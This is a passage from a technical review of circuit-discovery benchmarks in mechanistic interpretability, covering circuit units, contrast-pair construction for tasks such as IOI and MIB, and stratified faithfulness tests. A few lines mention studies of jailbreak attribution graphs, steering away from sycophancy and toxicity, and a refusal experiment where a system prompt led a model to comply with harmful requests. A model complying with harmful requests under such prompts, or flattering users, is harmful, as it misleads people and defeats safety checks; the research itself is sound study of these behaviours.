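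Claude 3.5 Sonnet can write and apply the schema. This worked better when Claude also received a mask showing which tokens most affected the model under study. For the year-span task, the human schema and the one Claude wrote with the mask both separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. On the same task, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Haklay and colleagues also found smaller circuits on IOI and on a gender-bias task, including in Llama-3-8B.

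Position-specific edges make the graph much larger, and its size then varies with the length of the prompt. The schema is also one more choice that the benchmark has to fix. To compare both kinds of circuit fairly, a benchmark has to count an ordinary edge once for every position at which it stays open. In a 15-token prompt, one ordinary edge counts as 15 position-specific edges.

### Learned features and their errors

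Individual neurons offer finer detail than heads, but they are rarely easy to interpret. In MLP blocks, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out, an interpretable feature typically combines very many neurons, so a circuit of neurons can become intractably large. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, its features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

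$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. The last term, $\epsilon(x)$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features do not capture.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated both features and error terms as nodes. They used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the errors made up 1–15% of the variance of its activations. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", across four sentence structures. They measured faithfulness with mean ablation. They did so only from layer 2 onwards because components in early layers tend to respond to specific words, which may not recur in the held-out sentences.

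Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because an error node counts as one node, just like a single neuron, even though it is a whole vector as wide as the activation. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

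So the treatment of errors partly determines what the score measures. If the test drops them, a circuit with all the right features can still fail because the SAE is poor. If the test keeps them but doesn't count them toward the circuit's size, the circuit gets credit for computation that nobody has explained. In this case the errors alone were not enough for the task, since removing a few feature nodes eliminated the performance even with every error left in place. A benchmark could report scores with and without errors, and count each error node as a complete vector. It would still need a rule for counting features, since MIB's formula counts neurons and a feature usually involves many of them.

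Feature circuits can also be readable without being very faithful. To keep the number of labels manageable, Marks and colleagues interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Features also aren't always better units than neurons. In MIB's other track, where methods must locate a given variable inside an activation, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features had no advantage.

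Newer work often uses transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP block from its input through sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders and drew attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other on one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoders' reconstructions, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction errors back. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt that supplied the errors.

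*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a mean KL divergence from the original model of 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them, over ten samples. Adding the errors back guarantees a close match however bad the transcoders are, so the low figure does not prove the paper's claim that error nodes make the graph faithful. The 46.96 is the informative figure because it measures how poorly the features reproduced the model's behaviour by themselves.

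Developers of these graphs therefore also report how much influence passes through features rather than errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through features. Its graph completeness, the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, is about 0.95. Training the transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

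Both scores describe the graph, which could still be wrong about the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, also checks for this by removing one feature at a time in the unmodified model and comparing the changes in other features with those the graph predicts. A benchmark that accepts attribution graphs should include such a test.

### Circuits for a single prompt

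Wu and Barez also explain single prompts, but their query circuits consist of edges in the original model rather than a replacement model. Ordinary discovery methods do badly on single prompts because the noise in the gradients is no longer averaged out over many prompts. On IOI, 1,000-edge circuits made for single prompts recovered on average less than 50% of GPT-2 small's performance on those prompts, while a circuit of the same size made for the whole task recovered about 65% on the dataset.

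The usual faithfulness score is also unstable on single prompts, since it divides by the gap between the model's results on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and this gap can be tiny. Wu and Barez replace it with normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\text{NDF} = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right)$$

$L$ is the performance metric, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit, $q$ the prompt and $q'$ its counterfactual. NDF is 1 if the circuit performs exactly like the model and 0 if its performance differs from the model's by at least the whole gap. On one exam question about marketing, the usual score was 2.15, which makes the circuit look more than twice as good as the model, but its NDF was 0.

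To find better circuits, they write nine paraphrases of the prompt, score the edges and build a circuit separately for each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit with the highest NDF on the original prompt. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this gave an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, for the same NDF.

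Some of this improvement must come from selection, because Wu and Barez report the same score, on the same prompt, that the procedure uses to choose the winning circuit. But they also have evidence that the winners' advantage is not due only to chance. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed gender bias, they switched off the gender-related SAE features they had identified in each circuit. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. Still, a benchmark that ranks single-prompt methods should give every method the same number of attempts, or choose the winning circuit on one paraphrase and score it on another.

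### Models trained with sparse weights

Circuits can also be small because of how the model was built. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

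For 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a fixed target under mean ablation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects that a quotation mark opened the string, and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end.

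Circuits this small let researchers predict how a model will behave. Another of them measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole prompt, so the signal should fade in long lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model fails on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability fail on them too.

The nine edges can't be compared with the 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit, because each IOI edge carries a whole vector between components. The 16-fold difference is a fairer comparison, because Gao and colleagues used the same units for both kinds of model. Even so, the units may favour sparse models, whose training discourages spreading one concept over many neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this suspicion. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one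 by one in sparse models, but not in Pythia-70M, the ordinary model used for comparison.

These models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They are useful test cases for a benchmark, but their circuit sizes belong in a separate table from those of ordinary models.

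### When the comparison creates the result

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined how much such choices change a conclusion. They trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters on nine synthetic tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Four of the tasks need one proof rule and the other five need several. The models ranged from dense to 90% sparse. From each model, they extracted a compact circuit, a broader graph that includes the surrounding connections, and the smallest graph they could find that kept the loss within a fixed limit.

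They then asked whether a dense and a 75% sparse model use the same circuit. They listed the top ten attention heads in each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. They did the same for groups of connections.

| What they compared | Overlap on solved prompts | Overlap on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by numbering | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
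| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups of connections, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

An overlap of 0.666 means that about eight of the ten heads are the same. But many heads had equal scores, and the program picked tied heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the lists shared about one head in every two comparisons. The overlap between groups of connections was no greater than expected by chance.

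A high overlap can also be close to chance. Two extractions from the same model had an overlap of 0.78–0.80, but random circuits of the same size reached 0.75–0.77 at 75% sparsity.

Circuit size was more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three methods of preparing the models for reinforcement learning and ranked the methods by the share of nodes in the models' circuits. Merging or separating the query and key nodes never changed this ranking, but raising the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08 did. They recommend that every study state which graph it reports, the extraction rule and threshold, how it scores components and breaks ties, whether query and key nodes are separate, the level at which it compares circuits, and the random baseline.

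## Building the contrast pairs

After choosing a circuit's units, the builder needs prompts that reveal it. Patching detects only what differs between the clean and counterfactual prompts, so the counterfactual partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues write that it does so "to a large extent".

### One prompt and three counterfactuals

Take again the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". MIB has eight types of counterfactual for each IOI prompt. Three of them look like this when applied to the sentence about the store:

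| Prompt | Names, in order | Right answer | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Mary, John, John | Mary | – |
| Names swapped | Mary, John, Mary | John | 1 |
| One name replaced at random | Mary, John, Bob | none | 1 |
| All names replaced | Fred, Max, Max | Fred | 3 |

Swapping the name in the second clause keeps both candidates in the sentence and still repeats one of them. A component that only detects that some name has occurred twice does the same thing in both runs, so its effect cancels out. So does the effect of a component that raises the scores of Mary and John equally above all other names. The remaining difference between the runs comes from the signal about which of the two names to avoid and the heads that act on it.

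Replacing the same name with Bob removes the repetition. The components that detect repetition now behave differently in the two runs, so the comparison picks them out, along with the later steps that use their signal. Mary and John are both still in the first clause, so components that only make them available as candidates cancel out again. Mueller and colleagues use this counterfactual for their IOI circuits.

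The sentence with Bob complicates the score because it has no right answer, and MIB's formula compares the right answer to the clean prompt with the right answer to the counterfactual. The natural substitute is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. This difference should fall to about zero with Bob and change sign after a swap. It averages 3.56 on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, so the gap between the clean prompt and the counterfactual would be about 3.6 with Bob and about 7.1 with the swap, if the model treats the names symmetrically.

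Replacing all the names keeps the pattern, because the second name is still the one that recurs. The signals that a name recurs and that it first stood in second place therefore cancel out. Only the names differ, so patching finds the components that carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The comparison also becomes easier, because if the score is Mary minus Fred, John does not affect it, and a model that copied either name from the first clause would look competent. Mueller and colleagues likewise note that when the alternative is a random name, the task is to prefer the right name to a random one, which differs from producing the right name.

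The swap changes both the identity of the recurring name, from John to Mary, and its place in the opening clause, from second to first. Two other MIB counterfactuals each change only one of these. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" changes the place but not the identity, so the answer is still Mary. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" changes the identity but not the place. Mueller and colleagues use all three counterfactuals in MIB's other track, which is about locating variables.

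### The construction procedure

A builder can construct the pairs in six steps:

1. Choose one feature to change, and write down everything that must stay the same.
2. Match the prompts in length, so that every unchanged word has the same position in both. EAP and EAP-IG subtract the activations of the two prompts position by position.
3. Use answers that are a single token in every model under test, because the score reads only the model's next token. Mueller and colleagues checked each name by running "I am" followed by the name through every model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
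4. Check that the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that cannot do the task has no circuit for it. (For a counterfactual without a right answer, such as the one with Bob, the equivalent check is that the model has no strong preference between the candidates.)
5. Fix the mapping from each prompt to its counterfactual and publish it, so that every method faces the same comparison.
6. Reserve some names and objects for the hidden test set and use them nowhere else. A circuit that works only for certain words will then lose faithfulness, and the hidden set also guards against tuning.

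*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) shows how much work most of these steps take in practice. The study looked for the circuit that makes a model expect a person or a thing at the end of an unfinished sentence. BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar, has a set of pairs on this distinction, but they differ only in the last word, such as "waitresses" and "picture". The model has to predict that word, so it can't be part of the prompt. Without it the two prompts are identical, so patching between them would find nothing.

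Punzo and colleagues put the contrast in the verb. "The victim was examined by the" is naturally followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by a thing. Many nouns could follow each prompt, so they took the average score of more than 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average for more than 400 nouns for things. Averaging reduces the influence of any single noun that happens to suit a sentence, such as "captain" in a sentence about a ship.

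The researchers started with 20,000 pairs, made from word lists that GPT-5.4 suggested and they checked by hand. A second language model rated each prompt for plausibility, which left 16,305 pairs. Only 9,532 of those had a single-token noun and a single-token verb in all four models. A pair was then kept for a model only if that model preferred people after the first prompt and things after the second. Each model did so on 45–50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. This left 4,721 pairs for GPT-2 small, fewer than a quarter of the original 20,000.

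The last check may fail a pair even when the model distinguishes the verbs. If a model generally gives nouns for people higher scores than nouns for things, its score can move in the right direction from one prompt to the other and still be positive on both. The difference between the two scores, which Punzo and colleagues call the margin, would avoid this problem.

They also tested how much the answers help define the task. They kept the sentences, dropped the final "the" so a name could follow, and scored named people against named things. The original circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On the new answers, their faithfulness was 0.91 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.79 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.60 in Qwen 3 4B and 0.53 in GPT-2 small. A benchmark should therefore specify the answers as well as the prompts.

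### How MIB builds its pairs

MIB has four tasks. Besides IOI, they are arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because they had not. ARC comes in an easy and a challenging part, which MIB scores separately. The number of prompts varies greatly:

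| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 2,484 | 2,484 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB. It lists only 1,000 prompts in each test set for IOI, addition and subtraction, so anyone who reports a score on MIB should state which version of the data they used.

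The IOI sentences are built from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Mueller and colleagues divided all of these into four separate groups, one for each column of the table, so no name or object in the private test set occurs in the public data. They wrote each arithmetic problem in six phrasings. The multiple-choice and ARC counterfactuals use different answer letters or put the answers in a different order, and either change alters which letter is correct.

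With well-chosen pairs, a single intervention can distinguish between several hypotheses. One example in MIB's other track pairs 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, where only the first sum carries a one from the units to the tens. Suppose a researcher patches an activation from the second problem into the first. If the activation has no effect, the model still answers 42. If it encodes only whether a one is carried, the model should answer 32. If it encodes the finished result, the model should answer 77.

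The multiple-choice pairs also separate two hypotheses about what the patched activation contains. Suppose the right answer, "brown", is the fourth option in the clean prompt, with the letter D, and the second option in the counterfactual, where the letters are K, L, M and N. If the activation contains the position of the right answer, the model should answer B, the second letter of the clean prompt. If it contains the answer letter, the model should answer L. A counterfactual that moved "brown" to second place but kept the letters A to D could not separate these hypotheses, because the model should answer B under either one.

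According to Arad and colleagues, MIB focuses on model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy. GPT-2 small gets 92% on IOI but at most 9% on every other task, so MIB uses it only for IOI. Qwen-2.5 0.5B just misses the threshold on ARC Easy, with 73%. Llama-3.1 8B is the only model left for arithmetic and ARC Challenge. The rule does not quite fit the published accuracies, because MIB includes Llama-3.1 8B on IOI, where the model gets only 69% when it generates its answer freely. Mueller and colleagues also scored the models on ranking a fixed list of answers, which is easier, and the rule may refer to that measure.

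They exclude Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 from arithmetic for a different reason, which is that these models give every digit its own token. A two-digit answer then takes two predictions, and the first covers only the tens digit, so a score based on one token would be the same for 38 and 31. The accuracy rule would also have excluded both models. Gemma-2 reaches 74% on addition and 62% on subtraction, and Qwen-2.5 gets about a third of the problems right on each task.

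### Changing only the contrast

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, measured how much the result depends on the contrast. Their method finds a circuit for an unwanted behaviour and then uses it to steer the model away from that behaviour. It compares two sets of prompts instead of matched pairs: target prompts $D_+$, which show the behaviour, and contrast prompts $D_-$, which do not. The nodes are SAE features at several layers. An edge $e$ between features at two successive layers is present on a prompt if both features are active and their directions are similar enough. Its score is

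$$S(e) = P(e \mid D_+) - P(e \mid D_-)$$

where $P$ is the share of prompts on which the edge is present. The circuit consists of the 30 edges with the highest scores. To steer the model, the researchers average the directions of the circuit's features at each layer and push the model's activations away from this average.

The sensitivity test on Gemma-2-2B covered two behaviours, toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed). It kept the target prompts and replaced only the contrast prompts, first with a new sample from the same source, then with text from Wikipedia (WikiText) and finally with general web pages (OpenWebText). For comparison, it also redrew both sets at random.

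| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample, same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| WikiText | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

Edge overlap is the same ratio as in Sheng and Fu's comparison, always measured here against the original circuit. The reduction is how much the average probability of the behaviour falls after steering.

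For toxicity, the two circuits shared only 4 of their 30 edges (an overlap of 0.07), but steering with the new circuit still achieved about 70% of the original reduction. Redrawing both sets alone lowered the overlap to 0.43, so the 0.36 for WikiText may mostly reflect sampling noise, but 0.07 is clearly lower. Steering still works after such changes because it averages over features, and different sets of edges can produce similar averages. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right edges.

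For sycophancy, using WikiText or OpenWebText for contrast produced circuits that shared no edges with the original and had no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format. The target prompts are multiple-choice questions and ordinary text is not, so the comparison picks out whatever responds to multiple choice rather than to the user's opinion. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation, because the new sample from the same source presumably had the right format and still lost 80% of the effect.

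For refusals, the researchers used more closely matched prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same harmful request twice, once normally and once with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) that led the model to comply. Because the request doesn't change, features that only recognise harmful content cancel out. However, the system prompt does change, so features that respond to it could enter the circuit.

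### Tools for making and checking pairs

Much of this work is mechanical, and software can do it. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library called *CircuitKIT*. The user supplies a table of data and writes templates for the clean prompt, the clean answer, the counterfactual prompt and the counterfactual answer. The templates contain placeholders that refer to the table's columns, as in "The capital of {country} is", and the library fills them in row by row.

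It then compares the lengths of the two prompts in tokens and, by default, drops every pair whose lengths differ. It can also add neutral tokens to the counterfactual until the lengths match, or leave the pairs as they are. Seth and colleagues prefer dropping pairs because padding can create effects unrelated to the task. In their test on a dataset about refusals, dropping mismatched pairs removed 69 of 334 rows.

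CircuitKIT can generate counterfactuals for users who have none. Three of its standard strategies are meant to change the answer: one replaces a name with another of the same type, one replaces a content word, and one reverses who does what to whom. Two others, paraphrasing and adding an irrelevant sentence, are meant to preserve the answer, so they are suitable for testing a circuit's robustness but not for discovery. The strategies need a recognisable sentence structure, and there may be nothing for them to change in prompts for instruction-tuned models or in prompts about safety. Seth and colleagues recommend that users write their own counterfactuals in those cases.

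The library can also check a dataset before the user runs circuit discovery. Its eight core checks include equal length, single-token answers, the model's accuracy, the size of the logit difference, the balance between answers, and duplicate pairs. The dataset is rated green, yellow (discovery may be noisy) or red (unsuitable), with suggested repairs. None of the checks that Seth and colleagues list would detect unintended differences between the two prompts in a pair, so the builder has to look for those.

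Two of CircuitKIT's methods, IBCircuit and CD-T, need no counterfactual, so they can be used on data without natural pairs. But without a counterfactual, nothing cancels out the components that the model needs for almost any sentence. Their circuits may include these components, so benchmark designers should not expect them to match circuits found with contrast pairs.

### How faulty pairs show up in the data

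A length mismatch is the easiest fault to find. If "Mary" is one token and its replacement is two, every later word moves by one position. The method then compares the activation at "gave" in one prompt with the activation at a different word in the other, and effects appear in parts of the sentence that the builder never changed. Counting tokens catches most such pairs, but it misses those where a longer first name and a shorter second clause give the same total while the words in between are out of line. It is safer to compare the two prompts token by token, which catches these pairs too. In a sound pair, the prompts differ only where the builder intended, which is at one position for a swapped name and at three when all the names are new.

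An unintended second difference is harder to notice, because the pair can look correct and still produce a clear, repeatable circuit for the wrong feature. To check for one, the builder can compare the clean prompts with their counterparts on word frequency, punctuation, format and tone, or train a simple classifier on these properties and test whether it separates the two groups better than chance. The builder can also make pairs that differ only in the suspected property. If patching them returns the same edges, those edges probably respond to that property rather than the feature under study.

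IOI mostly avoids this problem by symmetry. Any name can be the right answer in one sentence and the wrong one in another, so a model's bias toward particular names averages out. The animacy pairs lack this symmetry because each verb always calls for the same kind of noun. "Examined" and "blinded" also differ in frequency and in whether they describe something bad happening. The circuit could depend partly on such properties, or on particular verbs. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend better control of word frequency and test sets with words that don't appear in the discovery set. MIB already separates the names and objects in its IOI data this way.

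The builder can use the model's scores to detect counterfactuals that leave the answer unchanged. For example, reversing "Mary and John" in the first clause keeps Mary as the answer and barely changes the difference between the scores for Mary and John. Patching then has almost nothing to recover, and the faithfulness score becomes unstable because its denominator is this small change. Before discovery, the builder should plot the change for every pair and look for values near zero. CircuitKIT warns about pairs that carry no signal and marks a faithfulness score as invalid when the denominator is too small.

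Filtering can leave only the easy cases, and this won't be apparent from the remaining pairs, on which the full model's accuracy is 100% by construction. Benchmark designers should therefore report how many pairs they lost at each step, publish the rejected pairs, and compare the margins before and after filtering. Even requiring single-token words affects the sample, because tokenizers tend to give common words their own token and split rare ones.

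Filtering by correct answers also makes it harder to compare models. Each model keeps a different set of pairs, so a difference between two circuits may come from the prompts rather than the models. Punzo and colleagues therefore also ran discovery on a set of pairs that all four models shared. For their main circuits, they used 500 pairs per model with a margin above 0.5, then tested each circuit on all the other pairs that the model had answered correctly, including those with smaller margins. This tests whether a circuit found on pairs with large margins also works on pairs with smaller ones. It doesn't cover the pairs that the model got wrong, which were more than half of the 9,532 for every model.

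## Dividing the prompts into strata

Even with sound contrast pairs, a circuit may work on some prompts of a task and fail on others. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 on ordinary IOI sentences, which make up 80% of the test prompts, and 0.25 on sentences that name three people, which make up the other 20%. Its average faithfulness is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers usually accept the smallest circuit that reaches a target of at least 0.80, so this one would pass although it fails on a fifth of the prompts. The average also depends on the ratio of prompts that the benchmark's builder chose. With equal numbers of both kinds, the same circuit would score 0.60.

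Dividing the prompts into strata, groups that share a stated property, and scoring each stratum separately would expose the circuit above. It would not expose a circuit that passes on every stratum because it combines several mechanisms. The mixture of addition problems and box puzzles produced such a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Rai and colleagues found the same with other tasks. For each of ten combinations of model and task pair, they ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of the two tasks. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task of the pair, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing a repeated list of names scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the lists, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both.

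An even mixture is not necessary. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's own faithfulness once IOI sentences made up 30% of the data. Nor does every mixture end this way. Plain EAP showed the effect in seven of nine pairs, and its circuit for addition and box puzzles scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the puzzles. A builder therefore has to discover circuits on separate strata as well as test them there:

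1. Choose the properties that define the strata.
2. Discover a circuit on each stratum, with the same method, the same circuit size and the same number of prompts.
3. Test every circuit on held-out prompts from every stratum and enter the scores in a transfer matrix.
4. Estimate a noise floor, the difference between two scores that chance alone could produce.
5. Report the worst stratum beside the average.

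### Choosing the strata

Strata can differ in template, syntax, complexity, domain, word frequency or difficulty for the model. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing. Applied to the sentence about the store, some of their changes to IOI look like this:

| Change | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
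| Order of names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Third name | When Mary, John and Sam went to the store, John and Mary gave an apple to | Sam |
| Filler text | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was on the phone. John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Letters for names | When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave an apple to Person | Y |

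They compared two variants only if both belonged to the same kind of change, so that they could attribute a failure to that change.

Some of these changes affect more than the prompt's complexity. In an ordinary IOI sentence, the answer is the name that occurs only once. With the filler text, both names occur twice, so the model has to use a different rule, perhaps based on who acted last. GPT-2 small's accuracy drops from about 99% to 68%. Adding a third name also changes the contrast, because the counterfactual replaces two names instead of one. If the circuits for two strata differ, the cause could be the complexity, the new rule or the new contrast. A benchmark builder can catch this early by writing down, for each stratum, the rule that solves it and the tokens that its counterfactual changes.

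Word properties also tend to occur together. Rare words are longer on average and more often begin with a capital letter. When Bayat Makou and colleagues divided words into frequency bands, they therefore used only lowercase words and matched the distribution of word lengths across the bands. This left 703 words in each of four bands. The fifth and rarest band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately from the main comparison.

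### Filling the transfer matrix

The table below shows part of a transfer matrix that Rai and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each row is a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, and each column is a set of test prompts.

| Circuit found on | Two names | Filler text | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Filler text | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three names | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

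Strata can differ in how much of the model's behaviour any circuit of this size recovers, so the fair comparison is within a column. For a circuit $C_i$ from stratum $i$, the shortfall on stratum $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is the test set of stratum $j$. The circuit from two-name sentences has a shortfall of 0.98 − 0.57 = 0.41 on three names. In the other direction the shortfall is 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08, so the circuit from three-name sentences does better on two names than the circuit found there.

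Rai and colleagues estimated each stratum's noise floor by drawing two random samples, with replacement, from its 200 test prompts, scoring the stratum's own circuit on both and recording the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the floors of both strata. The median floor was 0.056, but the floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219. For one variant, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to keep track of boxes named by colour, the floor was about 1.22 because the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. The researchers excluded the one pair that involved this variant.

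By this rule, the circuit from three-name sentences fails on the filler text, where it scores 0.91, because its shortfall (0.064 before rounding) exceeds the floor of 0.047. A benchmark that required a score of only 0.80 would accept the circuit. Both rules are defensible. A fixed threshold shows whether the circuit is good enough for some purpose, while the shortfall shows whether a better circuit of the same size is known.

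For each row, the benchmark can then report the average and worst scores across strata. The circuit from two-name sentences averages 0.77 over the three strata, with a worst score of 0.57. The one from three-name sentences averages 0.96, with a worst score of 0.91. Because of measurement noise, the worst score tends to fall as the number of strata grows, even if the circuit is equally faithful on all of them. If eight strata all have a true faithfulness of 0.85 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest of the eight measurements will average about 0.82. Benchmark designers should therefore fix the list of strata and compare worst scores only between methods tested on the same list.

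### How often circuits transfer

Rai and colleagues applied the rule to 136 pairs of variants in three models, with EAP-IG circuits.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Box puzzles | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly describe a single task, because the box puzzles supply 101 of the 136 pairs. These pairs aren't independent either. Eight versions of the puzzle, which differ in which box on the list the question is about, yield 28 pairs per model from only eight circuits.

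Rai and colleagues say a one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two are distinct and partly overlap. Their matrices suggest a third possibility, that some circuits are better than others. On four of the six other IOI variants in GPT-2 small, the variant's own circuit scored lower than the one found on sentences that name the giver first. On passive sentences, the giver-first circuit scored 0.85 and the passive circuit scored 0.52. When discovery goes badly on one stratum, almost any circuit will transfer to it and its own circuit will transfer poorly. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence about mechanisms. Comparing circuits of equal faithfulness instead of equal size would reduce the problem.

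The rule also does not penalise scores above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for puzzles with eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on puzzles with two boxes. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour almost twofold. Of the 817 scores in the paper, 125 are below 0 or above 1. A benchmark could avoid counting such exaggeration as success by comparing how far scores are from 1.

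The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Three of them, one per model, compared IOI sentences containing names with versions that used letters instead. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Three more pairs compared box-puzzle questions about the last box with questions about an earlier one. The seventh paired three names with filler text.

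Not all seven are equally convincing. In one pair of box puzzles on Qwen, one of the two shortfalls was 0.059, just above the floor of 0.053, and that floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for how the circuit might differ with a new discovery sample. The result for letters is more solid, but it may concern only the first steps of the computation. Components in early layers tend to respond to particular words, so the two circuits could process their input differently at first and then perform the same computation. Keeping all the edges of the first few layers open and filling the matrix again could test this. If transfer recovers, the later mechanism is probably shared.

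### Letting the model group the prompts

A builder who chooses strata by hand has to guess which properties matter to the model. Rai and colleagues propose to group prompts by their attribution patterns instead. For each prompt separately:

1. EAP-IG scores every edge.
2. The program keeps the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, and records each edge as kept or not.

It then compresses these records to 20 numbers per prompt and uses *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar records. Circuit discovery runs separately on each group.

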